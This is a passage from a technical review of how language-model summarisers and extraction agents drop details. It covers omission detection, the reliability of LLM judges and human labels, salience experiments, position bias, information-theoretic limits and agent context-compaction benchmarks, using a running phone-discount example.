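This could be less damaging for extracted findings, because numbers and brand names have few synonyms. The unadjusted AUROC for quantities was 0.888, though this was based on only 20 pairs. However, the method failed on a summary that replaced "two years" with "several years".

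Analytical answers would add two difficulties. First, the same figure may appear in the printout, the prose and a chart label, and an edit that misses one copy leaves the fact in place. Some of the 12 pairs that an automated check found defective had this fault, although removing all 12 barely changed the results. Second, the replacement value may contradict a statement about something else. Changing F's 11.5% to 14% is safe, but changing it to 25% would make F the most generous brand and contradict the line about H, which never mentions F. The summary's probability would then drop, and the method would wrongly count F as covered.

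COVERAGE-TRACE also needs someone to choose the fact to test, and it requires access to a model's token probabilities. It is better suited to checking a doubtful case than to searching for omissions.

### How reliable LLM judges are

Most evaluations rely on an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads the source and the summary and decides whether something is missing. Fox and colleagues tested how well this works by making copies of clinical notes that they had checked against transcripts of the consultations, and putting a single error in each copy. In 293 copies they removed a fact, and in 202 they added or altered one.

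Eight versions of a judge scored each faulty note and its clean original. When the fault was added or altered content, the judges ranked the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When it was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Given one note at a time, as in real use, none of the eight could identify the notes with omissions without also flagging a large share of the good ones. Voting and rewording the prompt hardly helped.

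Fox and colleagues think the judges struggled because an omission leaves no text to examine. So they had a model list the facts in the transcript, then mark each one as present or absent in the note. This raised correct rankings to 79% on a held-out set of notes. The separate verdicts mattered more than the list, since the original judge improved only about a third as much when it was given the same kind of list but still asked for one overall score.

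Averaging those verdicts makes omissions harder to detect, because the notes had about 38 facts each and one missing fact barely changes the average. Clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929. Flagging a note whenever a critical fact was absent caught 20.6% of the faulty notes, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% at the same rate of false alarms. An insight list can have the same problem, because a summary can cover 91% of the insights and still omit the one number that somebody needed.

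Even the improved methods miss most omissions. Across the full set, the fact-by-fact pipeline caught 24.6% of the faulty notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt with the same procedure and more room to reason caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Omissions are probably harder to detect in clinical conversations than in tables, because a model has to work out which facts a rambling consultation established, whereas the eight averages are already in a printout.

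Ramnath and colleagues also used closed questions, asking about each turn of a conversation separately, and got a better result from one judge. GPT-5's balanced accuracy at spotting missed turns was 82.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.3% on the same task. Both are 2025 models and newer ones may do better, but the gap is a reason to test a judge before trusting it.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. DeLucia and colleagues compared three models' judgments of whether chatbots' medical answers were complete with those of clinicians, and the AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. When judge and clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases, which an overall agreement rate would not have shown. In one case, the judge flagged missing safety advice about conditions such as pre-eclampsia,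 but the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on a pregnant woman's abdomen. The judges had no source document to compare with, which makes the task harder than checking an extraction.

### How reliable human labels are

Human judgement is the usual standard, but it is not very consistent either. In OmitEHR's validation, two clinicians labelled whether 300 source sentences appeared in a summary. They agreed on 81%, with a weighted kappa of 0.65. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect.) GPT-5-mini's kappa with each clinician was lower, at 0.45 and 0.41. But in the 58 cases where both clinicians disagreed with the model, a third annotator who didn't know the earlier labels agreed with the model 26 times.

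Judging whether a detail is important is harder than judging whether a summary includes it. Fox and colleagues found that two language models grading the importance of the same details agreed with a kappa of only 0.18. With a written rubric, two models from different companies reached 0.66. The two comparisons used different models and items, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference, but writing down the criteria takes little effort.

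People differ on importance too. When Bedi and colleagues applied CARE's thresholds to short visit notes, the share of omissions left unshown was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by another's. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports how closely different scoring rubrics agree when ranking the same outputs, on a scale where 1 is identical order and 0 is no relation. In its later experiments, agreement was typically 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's and a model's. Clinician-model agreement had caught up partly because the clinicians agreed with each other less than in earlier experiments.

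Existing expert summaries are unreliable as an answer key. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with the corresponding transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common kind of discrepancy in the larger collection. If an extraction agent were scored against an analyst's old notes, any facts the analyst had left out would also be missing from the answer key.

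### A protocol for analytical answers

The following procedure combines the parts that worked. Nobody appears to have tried the whole of it on analytical answers.

1. Save the complete analytical answer, including the code output, before the extraction agent runs.

2. Have two people write down what the request requires, without seeing the extracted list. They should mark each item as required or optional under a written rule, such as "if the user asks for each member of a group, every member is required", and settle disagreements before scoring. In the phone example, this produces eight required items.

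3. Read the names and values from the code output with a program wherever possible. This avoids a fact list that already has the gaps it is supposed to reveal.

4. Ask a closed question about each item, such as "Can a reader who has only this list state brand F's average discount?" The judge, human or machine, should quote the words that supply the answer. If they are missing, it should record whether the whole finding is gone or only its details.

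5. Report item recall and coverage separately, along with the number of answers that lost at least one required item and the length of the list. Without the length, an agent could get a perfect score by copying the entire answer.

6. Test the judge on lists with planted omissions and on complete lists. A hundred planted omissions are enough to estimate its catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

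The last step also allows a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

If a judge had the same catch rate (24.6%) and false-alarm rate (2.7%) as Fox and colleagues' pipeline and flagged 10% of a tool's answers, the estimated share of answers with an omission would be (10 − 2.7) / (24.6 − 2.7), or about 33%. This assumes that the judge catches natural omissions as often as planted ones, so people should also read a random sample of the answers the judge passed.

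## Experiments on what models choose to keep

What a model leaves out of a summary depends on its priorities, so a count of omissions doesn't predict which parts of the next answer it will drop. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues inferred these priorities from what models kept as their summaries got shorter.

### Summarising one text at five lengths

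The experiments used 13 models, ranging from small open ones such as OLMo 7B to GPT-4o. The texts were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language technology and 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers. Models that accept long inputs also summarised 90 meeting transcripts. Each model summarised each of its texts five times at each of five word limits (10, 20, 50, 100 and 200). The prompt gave the word limit but did not specify a reader or purpose.

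Comparing the summaries requires a common list of things they might contain. GPT-4o read a sample of the summaries and wrote questions that they answer, such as what a trial's main outcome was. Trienes and colleagues grouped questions with the same meaning and merged the remaining overlaps by hand, which left between 10 and 21 questions for each kind of text. A smaller model answered every question from the full text and split each answer into atomic claims, about 6.5 per answer for the clinical trials. An entailment checker then tested each claim against each summary. The score for question *t* and summary *s* is

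answerability(*t*, *s*) = (1 / |*A*|) × Σ *e*(*a*, *s*),

where *A* is the set of claims in the full answer to *t*, the sum runs over every claim *a* in that set, and *e*(*a*, *s*) is 1 if the summary entails the claim and 0 if it doesn't.

In the phone example, the extraction agent's line about brands H and A scores 0.25 on "What is each brand's average discount?", the same as its item recall. It scores 1 when the question is "Which brand gives the largest average discount?"

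Averaging these scores over all texts that answer the question produces a *content salience map*, a grid with a row for each question and a column for each summary length. A question that the 10-word summaries still answer has high salience for the model. If its score only rises at 100 or 200 words, the model mostly leaves that information out of shorter summaries.

The map's questions come from summaries that models wrote, so information that models leave out even from 200-word summaries may never get a row. For example, a map of phone-discount answers built this way could easily have no question about the brands in the middle.

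### The finding stays and the statistics go

For clinical trials, even the 10-word summaries tend to convey the study's focus and the condition being treated. Study design and statistical significance appear mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Models don't just keep the kinds of information that are common in trial abstracts. Only 26% of the abstracts report adverse effects, for example, but when an abstract does, its summaries mention them fairly consistently.

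Trienes and colleagues also asked 18 experts to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. Three physicians rated the questions about trials. The models rated the same questions, and the researchers converted the answerability scores to the same scale. These are five of their examples:

| Question about a trial | Priority in models' summaries | Models' stated rating | Physicians' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
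| What was the main outcome? | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| How did the treatment and control groups compare? | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| What significant statistical results does it report? | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| How did the researchers select and divide participants? | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| What are the implications or recommendations? | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

All three physicians gave the statistical results the top rating, but the models summarised them as if they had been rated 2.5. The models nearly always kept the implications, although one physician wrote that readers should work those out for themselves.

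The answerability scores behind these ratings come from the 200-word summaries. If the scores were converted linearly from 0–1 to 1–5, a rating of 2.5 means the summaries contained only about 38% of the claims about significant results. The abstracts averaged 290 words, so the models had room for most of the original text, and lack of space can't fully explain the omissions.

The summary reports that a treatment worked and what doctors might do about it but leaves out the figures, which looks a lot like a missing detail. An extraction agent that summarised the same way would name the most generous brand but leave out the values used to compare the brands.

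The prediction is weaker for a missing insight such as brand F's 11.5%, because that figure is part of what the user asked for, whereas a significance test qualifies a finding. The extraction agent may also see the user's question, which should raise the priority of all eight averages. The models in the experiment didn't have this guidance, and Trienes and colleagues recommend telling a model explicitly which content has priority.

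### Stated and observed salience

The priorities in a model's summaries (its *observed* salience) barely changed when the researchers repeated the experiment. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.98, only slightly above the 0.92 for a baseline that picked content at random. The baseline scored this high because averaging over a whole collection of texts smooths out most of the variation, and probably also because some questions are easy to answer from almost any excerpt.

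A stricter test compares individual claims. On a scale where 0 is chance, two runs of the same model scored about 0.80 for agreement on which claims to include for clinical trials and 0.75 for the other texts. Agreement fell slightly as the summaries got longer. Trienes and colleagues suggest that each text has less important topics that may or may not be included when there is spare room. An extraction agent might therefore record brand H in every run but brand F in only some.

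A model's stated salience, measured by asking for its priorities, correlated with its observed salience at only 0.33 on average, ranging from 0.12 for OLMo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. Some models also gave unstable ratings; OLMo's, for example, correlated at just 0.20 between runs.

GPT-4o's ratings of importance were fairly stable and correlated with the experts' at 0.53, but its summaries correlated with the experts' ratings at only 0.25. It could therefore give a sensible answer about what matters and then write a summary with different priorities. Similarly, an extraction agent might confidently say, if asked, that brand F's discount is important even though it had just left it out.

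The interestingness scores in InsightLens also measure stated salience (what a model says is important), so they are poor evidence of what the agent would leave off the list. Running the agent on a few saved answers and checking what it omits is a much better test.

It may eventually be possible to read these priorities from a model's internal activations. In *What Matters to an LLM?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict which words a model's summaries would keep, based on its activations as it processed the source. The predictions were clearly better than when the networks used copies of the models with random weights. This suggests that some of the ranking already exists when the model reads the text, although Zhou and colleagues have no direct way to control it.

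### Do models and people disagree?

Trienes and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.24 between the models' observed salience and the human ratings, but the evidence that models prioritise the wrong information is mixed.

The experts didn't agree with each other either. The correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for clinical trials, but only 0.26 for related-work sections and 0.16 for astrophysics. No model can match every rater when the raters want different things. The experts also rated questions in general, and their ratings may not reflect what they would include in their own summaries.

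The random baseline correlated with the human ratings at 0.22, almost as well as the models did. For clinical trials it reached 0.31, higher than GPT-4o's 0.24. For meetings, however, four of the models scored between 0.51 and 0.59, compared with 0.16 for the baseline. So models can match people's priorities quite well where people share a convention about what a summary should contain. It is an open question whether analysts share such a convention for data-analysis findings.

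*Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of newer models. Nakayashiki and Watanabe, who both work at Glasp, a company that makes a highlighting tool, used 120 web documents, each of which at least twelve people had highlighted for their own purposes. They asked models to rank the sentences by importance and kept the top 20%. They then compared each popular sentence with less popular ones of similar length from a similar place in the same document.

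GPT-5.4 kept 38.4% of the popular sentences and 19.9% of the comparable ones. The researchers gave one human reader the same test, scoring that person against all the others. The reader's advantage over chance was 0.182, GPT-5.4's was 0.184 and Claude Opus 5's was 0.230. By this measure, current models predict what a group of readers wants about as well as one of those readers does.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe discuss the conflict with the earlier result but don't resolve it. Differences in method may explain it. Their readers chose passages unprompted, while the experts in the earlier study filled in a rating scale. Nakayashiki and Watanabe had models rank sentences instead of writing summaries, as in the earlier study, and controlled for position and length. Newer models may also be better.

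The most important difference for extraction agents is probably that they write text, while the models in this test only ranked existing sentences. A model that selects a whole sentence keeps every name and number in it, so the test can't detect details lost in rewriting. The models' advantage also fell by more than half when they could keep only 5% of the document, and a list of findings is often a very small part of a long analysis. Even when it could keep 20%, GPT-5.4 left out more than 60% of the sentences that readers favoured.

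Sentences with a digit were slightly less common among the readers' highlights than among comparable sentences, and the model also selected them slightly less often. Favouring sentences without numbers may work for general web articles, but it would be a poor way to summarise a table of discounts.

Asking the model to rank sentences by importance for compression worked about twice as well as asking which ones a typical reader would highlight. *How Aligned are Human Chart Takeaways and LLM Predictions?* (2024) also found that models were poor at guessing what readers would notice in charts. In one example, people looking at the prices of three drinks at two bars tend to compare the same drink across the bars, but the model predicted that they would compare the three drinks within one bar. An instruction to "include what the analyst will want to know" may therefore be less useful than a list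 of what to include.

### Newer models and numerical sources

Zhou and colleagues also ran the closest follow-up to the length experiment. They used seven models to generate 274,330 summaries of news articles, messenger chats and French call-centre conversations, at ten lengths from 10 to 100 words. They defined a word's importance as the share of the ten summaries, one at each length, that contain it.

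About half of the words that appeared in any of the ten appeared in only one. In the news articles and chats, main names and central events scored 0.9 or more, while supporting details typically scored between 0.4 and 0.6. The models largely agreed about the top 10–20% of words and differed more about the rest. This is consistent with an agent that reliably keeps the top and bottom of a ranking but sometimes omits the middle. However, six of the seven models were small open ones, and the seventh was DeepSeek-V3.1 from 2025. Counting single words also provides little evidence about whether a summary keeps a number with the right name.

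A summary can keep the main names and still contain few names overall. In *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of very short summaries of scientific papers, most models' summaries contained fewer named entities for their length than human ones. The top-ten list without titles is an extreme example.

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) avoids the blind spot in the content salience map by using a list of points written by a professional debater. The researchers asked eight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, about 28 contested topics such as capital punishment. The models had no source text, so a missing point shows what they left out when answering a question, not when summarising a text.

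With limits from 50 to 200 words, only 13.4% to 22.2% of the points were regulars, meaning that a model made them in at least half its answers at every length. Between 25.5% and 34.6% never appeared. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan caution that the share of regulars mostly reflects how much a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The answers with a 1,000-word limit are more informative. The higher limit increased coverage, but no model covered more than 58.4% of the points. All the models stopped well short of the limit, and Grok 4 averaged only 280 words.

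Nobody appears to have repeated the length experiment on tables or ranked lists. The nearest numerical evidence comes from *LATTE* (2025), a system in which a language model turns statistics about bank customers into written descriptions. The descriptions always mentioned the period the transactions covered, and 93% to 95% mentioned the share of days with a transaction. Two statistics about merchant categories appeared in only 25% to 40% of the descriptions, though they were always correct when included.

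The descriptions were accurate but had large gaps, and they left out some kinds of statistic far more than others. The experiment doesn't show that the model ignored the middle of a ranking. A small model checked the descriptions and may have missed categories that they mentioned in other words.

Models seem to leave out similar things when they describe charts. *ChartFI* (2026), a benchmark of chart descriptions, reports a faithfulness score of 0.95 for its best model, but finds that models capture only part of the insight when a chart combines several variables. They notice that trends differ between panels, but rarely explain the difference using all the relevant variables. This is partly a failure of analysis, since a model can't choose to omit a relationship it hasn't worked out.

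### How much position can explain

A simpler possible explanation for the lost middle is that models favour text near the start of their input, or near both ends, whatever that text contains. In the phone example, the table runs from the smallest discount to the largest, so brands A and H, which have the extreme values, are also the first and last rows. A preference for extreme values would therefore produce the same omission as a preference for the ends of a list.

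Older models favoured the beginning of a text when they summarised it. Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on ten collections of texts. They matched pairs of adjacent words in each summary to their place in the source to see which parts the summary drew on. Human summaries often drew heavily on the beginning too, but the models' summaries did so more strongly. On some long texts, the models used both the beginning and the end more than the middle.

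Half of the collections had sources of under 2,000 tokens, short enough to fit easily into the models' input. Yet on most of these, summaries still matched the human reference somewhat less well when the important content came later. Scores that didn't rely on a human reference showed no such decline, so the effect on quality is uncertain.

A later test found a smaller imbalance. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. They divided each source into thirds and used a statistical measure of similarity in meaning to compare each third with the summary. Average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning, 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle and 0.820 to 0.840 for the end. The average for the beginning never exceeded the average for the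 middle by more than 0.022.

In 5.94% of summaries, similarity to the beginning of the source exceeded similarity to the middle by more than 0.05, which Alessa and colleagues count as primacy bias. They don't report how many summaries favoured the middle by the same amount, so part of that figure may be ordinary variation. The measure is also too coarse to detect a missing value. A sentence about "discounts ranging from 4.1% to 19.6%" would resemble all three thirds of the phone table, although it names no brand.

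Position bias could still explain some omissions even if its average effect is small. Weng and colleagues' agent missed only about 4% of insights completely, and a bias that affects 6% of summaries could in principle cause failures that rare. Very short summaries may also be more prone to this bias. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-3.5 had a fairly mild preference for the beginning, while some other models had a strong one, especially when they had to be extremely brief.

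Some of the apparent preference for early text is due to its content. Zhou and colleagues found a moderate lean towards early words. It was strongest in news articles, where journalists put the main facts first, and weaker in casual chats, which have no such convention. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that keeping the first 20% of each document seemed to match readers' highlights better than chance, but the advantage vanished when they compared sentences from similar places.

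The length of the source also matters. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries of scientific papers scored higher than the models' summaries on informativeness, by 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.54 points for the longest third. *Attention Flows* (2026) finds that models summarising whole novels skip more chapters than people do in almost all cases. Neither result isolates the effect of where information appears in the source, but both suggest that a short source is easier to cover.

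A single reply in a data-analysis chat is very short by comparison, even with a table of eight brands, so a current model is unlikely to miss brand F because of where it appears. Position is more likely to matter in tools like Gu and colleagues', which process a whole conversation at once. In their study, the prose alone in an average session is more than 9,000 tokens long.

The film example is also hard to explain by position. A bias towards the start of a list should have preserved the first few titles, but the agent dropped all ten. A tendency to keep the general statement and drop its details explains that omission much better. For the brands, position could still affect which values the model keeps when it reports only some of them.

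Shuffling the rows would show whether the agent chooses brands by value or by position. An agent choosing by value would still report H and A wherever they appear in the table, while one choosing by position would report whichever brands come first and last. With eight brands in random order, those would be H and A only once in 28 times. Running the same answer through an extraction agent in a few dozen random orders would take little compute.

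## Why compression removes details, and what tests of it show

A summary line about two brands can't convey the discounts of the other six, whatever order the rows come in. Counting the different tables that would fit the line shows how much information is missing. It also shows why a model can shorten a trend more easily than a list of values.

### Counting the possible tables

Suppose a reader knows the names of the eight brands and that no two have the same average discount. The brands could rank in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 orders. Information theory measures this uncertainty in bits, and each bit halves the number of possibilities. Identifying a single order takes log₂(40,320), or about 15.3 bits.

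The extraction agent's line identifies the brands with the highest and lowest discounts. There are 8 × 7 = 56 such pairs, so the line gives log₂(56), or about 5.8 bits, of information about the order. The other six brands can still rank in 720 ways. Each of their discounts could be any of the 154 one-decimal figures between 4.1% and 19.6%, which allows more than 10 trillion combinations.

Values that follow a pattern can be summarised in far less space than arbitrary values, which have to be listed individually. If each brand discounted by two points more than the one before it, starting at 4%, a reader could rebuild all eight averages from that rule alone. The discounts in the invented table happen to rise in alphabetical order, which would be rare with real brand names. An agent that noticed this could have conveyed the whole ranking in a few words, but not the values.

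When a model has to be brief, a general statement conveys more than a number does. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, argue that specific values, exceptions and fine distinctions are lost first for this reason. In their example, a summary keeps the fact that the cancer drug erlotinib works against several related enzymes but omits the measurements of how well it works against each.

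The counting argument explains why details take more space, but it doesn't show that the agent had to drop them. Two characters of plain text take up 16 bits, which is enough to encode the full ranking, and all eight averages fit into one sentence. The agent left out the middle brands because it wrote less than it could have, and such a loss is unavoidable only for much longer lists.

### Two tables with the same summary

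If brand F's average discount were 9.5% instead of 11.5%, the agent's line would stay the same, because H would still have the largest discount and A the smallest. But the answer to the colleague's question about discounts over 10% would change. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *KVMEM* about agents that shorten their own working history. When two different histories produce the same summary, a reader who has only the summary can't answer a question that depends on the difference. A better model reading the same summary can't answer it either, though it may guess better.

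*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) puts the same limit in mathematical form, using a standard result called the data processing inequality:

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X).

*X* is the original text, *Z* is the summary and *A* is the answer to a later question. *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that shortening a text cannot add information about the answer. The paper gives exact values, units, dates and rejected options as examples of details that later questions often need.

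Much of the difficulty is that the agent writes the summary before it knows what people will ask later. If the extraction agent had known about the 10% threshold, it could have answered the colleague by adding six words, "F and G also exceed 10%". But that addition wouldn't tell a later reader which brands exceed 8%. To cover every possible threshold, the agent has to keep all eight values.

In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) work out how long a summary has to be for a given set of questions. *Compaction* replaces an agent's long working history with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working within its context window, the maximum amount of text a language model can take in at once.

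Tirmazi and colleagues model compaction as a game that computer scientists already understood well. Alice sees some data and sends Bob one message. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. They prove that the shortest summary that can answer a set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob do the same.

Known minimum lengths for the game therefore apply to summaries too, however capable the reader is. For example, a summary that lets a reader compare any two of the eight brands must be different for each of the 40,320 possible orders. The theorem can also show that some short summary would be enough, but not that a language model could write or use it.

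One of their examples is an agent that records which outside software packages a project uses. A user later asks whether any of them is on a list of packages with known security flaws. That list could name any package, so the summary has to identify the project's packages exactly, which takes roughly as much room as storing the project's full package list. The same problem arises when an analyst asks which brands exceed a threshold that wasn't known when the summary was written.

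In a practical test, Tirmazi and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens long, and used Anthropic's compaction service to summarise it. The prompt explained that every later question would ask whether a particular address was on the list. They then asked 200 such questions, half of them about addresses on the list, and repeated the experiment three times.

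The model was wrong 2% of the time when it could see the full list, but 50.5% to 55.5% of the time when it had only the summary, which is no better than guessing. The summaries were under 2,000 characters long and described the list in general terms, such as fake PayPal pages and sites about Montreal hockey. Even a perfect summary of that length would have led to errors on about a quarter of the questions, according to the known limit. A Bloom filter of the same size, a simple data structure designed for this kind of question, would have been wrong on about a third. The model therefore lost more information than it had to, even though the prompt specified the type of question in advance.

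This test covered only one service and one rather extreme task, since few people need an analyst's notes to cover 15,000 items. But the summaries failed in the same way as the one that mentioned the "top 10" films without their titles, by describing the group and leaving out its members.

### Summaries stay short when the source grows

The theory takes the length of the summary as given. In practice the model usually decides how much to write, and it doesn't write much more when the source is longer. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, tested four open models, two from the Llama family and two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. The sources were passages from Wikipedia with questions, and long dialogues. These are some of the averages:

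| Length of source (tokens) | Length of summary (tokens) | Summary as a share of source |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 981 | 47.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,297 | 15.8% |
| 32,768 | 1,391 | 4.2% |
| 98,304 | 3,015 | 3.1% |

The source grew 48-fold, but the summary grew only about threefold. Cim and colleagues suggest that the models learned a typical length from their training examples, in which summaries often run to half a page or a page. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

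They also conclude that asking for more detail makes little difference. This is somewhat too strong, because with the longest sources, gpt-oss-120B wrote four to five times as much when the prompt asked for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one. Even so, the detailed version was only about 4% as long as the source.

A word count controls summary length better than an adjective does, at least for short summaries. In the length experiment from *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, the strongest models came close to targets of up to 200 words, mostly regardless of the source's length. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025) reports similar results for targets of 25 to 200 words, though the model strayed further from the longer targets.

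Models control length less well when the requested summary is long. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) describes long summaries padded with repeated sentences or whole paragraphs. *LIFEBench* (2025), which tests whether models follow length instructions, found that even the best models did poorly with sources of more than 5,000 words. Its requests included much longer outputs, which may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the results for short targets.

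In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that newer models also have a ceiling on summary length. They asked three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to shorten agents' histories to set percentages of their original length, and let each model revise its summary up to 30 times. The models were mostly accurate for targets of 5% to 20%. But for the longest histories, averaging about 272,000 characters, the typical summary stayed at 12% to 14% whether the target was 20% or 80%.

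These habits matter much less for a single analytical answer. When the source was about 2,000 tokens long, the summaries in Cim and colleagues' test were nearly half its length, which would leave plenty of room for eight averages. If an extraction agent reduces such an answer to one sentence, its instructions are a more likely cause than a learned summary length. The habits matter more for a tool that reads a whole conversation at once, like the one by Gu and colleagues. When the source was roughly as long as an average session in Gu and colleagues' work, the summaries in Cim and colleagues' test were only about 16% of its length.

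Longer sources also make summaries less predictable. Cim and colleagues had each model summarise the same text ten times. The standard deviation of summary length was 20% to 34% of the average for a 4,000-token source, and 43% to 172% for a 96,000-token source. The summaries also became less similar in meaning, with average similarity scores falling from 0.65–0.83 to 0.47–0.62. Part of that drop may come from different wording, because the score doesn't measure whether individual facts match. Still, an analyst who extracts findings from the same long session twice should expect the two lists to differ.

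### Summarising in blocks

As a remedy, Cim and colleagues cut the history into blocks and have the model summarise them in parallel. For each block, the prompt contains the history up to the end of that block, with markers around the part to summarise. The model can see what came before, but it writes only about the marked text. The system then joins the summaries in the order of the blocks.

Summarising a text in blocks gives the user much more control over the summary's length. When gpt-oss-120B summarised 96,000 tokens of Wikipedia material with a concise prompt, the summary was 0.8% of the source's length in a single pass, 12.4% with blocks of 4,000 tokens and 28.2% with blocks of 2,000. Asking for a very detailed summary with blocks of 2,000 raised it to 51.0%.

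When scored by an LLM judge, smaller blocks also preserved more of the information needed to answer questions about the source. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the total length of the summary, so much of the benefit may come from keeping more text rather than from the smaller block size. The longer summary also fills the agent's context window sooner, which partly defeats the purpose of compaction.

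The effect on speed depended on the model. With blocks of 2,000 tokens, the time for a complete run on the Wikipedia tasks rose from 87 to 108 seconds for gpt-oss-20B but fell from 374 to 292 seconds for Llama 3.3 70B.

In a data-analysis chat, the obvious block is one question and its reply. InsightLens already uses such blocks, and Gu and colleagues' tool might well benefit from them too. But blocks only ensure that every reply gets some space in the summary. The model could still reduce a reply with eight averages to a line about H and A.

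### Whether an agent can carry on from a summary

A more practical test of compaction than counting facts is to check whether an agent can still finish its task. Chen and colleagues took 200 tasks in web research, software repair and office work with files, all of which an agent had solved in three out of three attempts. They stopped each task a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then summarised the history to about 10% of its length, and the agent continued from that summary.

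The agent now finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. Success ranged from 46.0% with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro to 68.5% with those by Claude Opus 5.

The summary may not have caused every failure. The agent could take only as many further actions as the original successful run had needed from the same point, and more than nine in ten failures happened because it ran out of actions. An agent with its full history might sometimes have run out too.

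But the summaries omitted a lot. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol list the information needed to continue each task, about 28 items on average, and check each item against the summaries. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. Among the failed runs, the agent repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often when the summary lacked an important fact. This is only an association, but it makes sense that an agent would redo work if its summary left out the result.

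Condensing an agent's history can occasionally help. In one research task, an agent had spent 145 rounds looking for a literary critic without settling on a candidate. Two search results pointed to the novelist Chinua Achebe, but the agent had opened neither. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary highlighted both, and the agent then confirmed the answer in three actions, compared with 49 from the same point in the original run.

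*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result. Their agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs from scratch and trained small language models. The researchers varied how long an agent's history could get before the agent had to summarise it, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the OpenAI models summarised 15 to 28 times per run on average.

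The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, barely changed. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored only 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest setting, compared with about 0.60 once the limit reached 260,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues used only a few tasks from each benchmark and ran each setting twice, so they could have missed a modest effect on the other two models.

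The amount of text kept explains part of the conflict. A quarter of the way through, software tasks in CompAct-Bench had histories averaging only 2,300 tokens, so a 10% summary was about 230 tokens long. Salle and colleagues' agents wrote ordinary summaries of far longer histories. Such a summary may well be less than 10% of the original, but a few thousand tokens can hold a task's main facts. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the office tasks in CompAct-Bench had the longest summaries and the lowest average success, 32%.

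Whether the agent can reread what it lost seems to matter more. Chen and colleagues also ran the software and research tasks with neither the history nor a summary. For software, the agent could still see the files it had already changed:

| Point in the run | Research, no summary | Research, with summary | Software, no summary | Software, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.9% | 52.9% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
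| 50% | 15.4% | 42.6% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 7.4% | 34.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

Later interruptions made research tasks harder to resume, because everything the agent had learned was in its history. Software repairs became easier to resume, since more of the work was already in the files. When a software task was interrupted early, the summary didn't improve the result.

All three of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks let the agent keep its work on disk. The agents also had hours to reread it, whereas in CompAct-Bench every extra look counted toward a tight limit. Salle and colleagues also gave partial credit, while CompAct-Bench gave credit only for finished tasks.

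An analyst who uses InsightLens can click back from the extraction agent's list to the original reply, much as a coding agent can reopen a file. But if another agent receives only the list, the list has to contain everything that agent needs, as with the research agent.

The effect of compaction also depends on the type of question. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a GPT-5 agent that relied on compaction scored 70.5 on a web-research benchmark but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the source. A request for each brand's average discount is like a small OOLONG-Pairs question, since it needs every row.

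### Instructions that exist nowhere else

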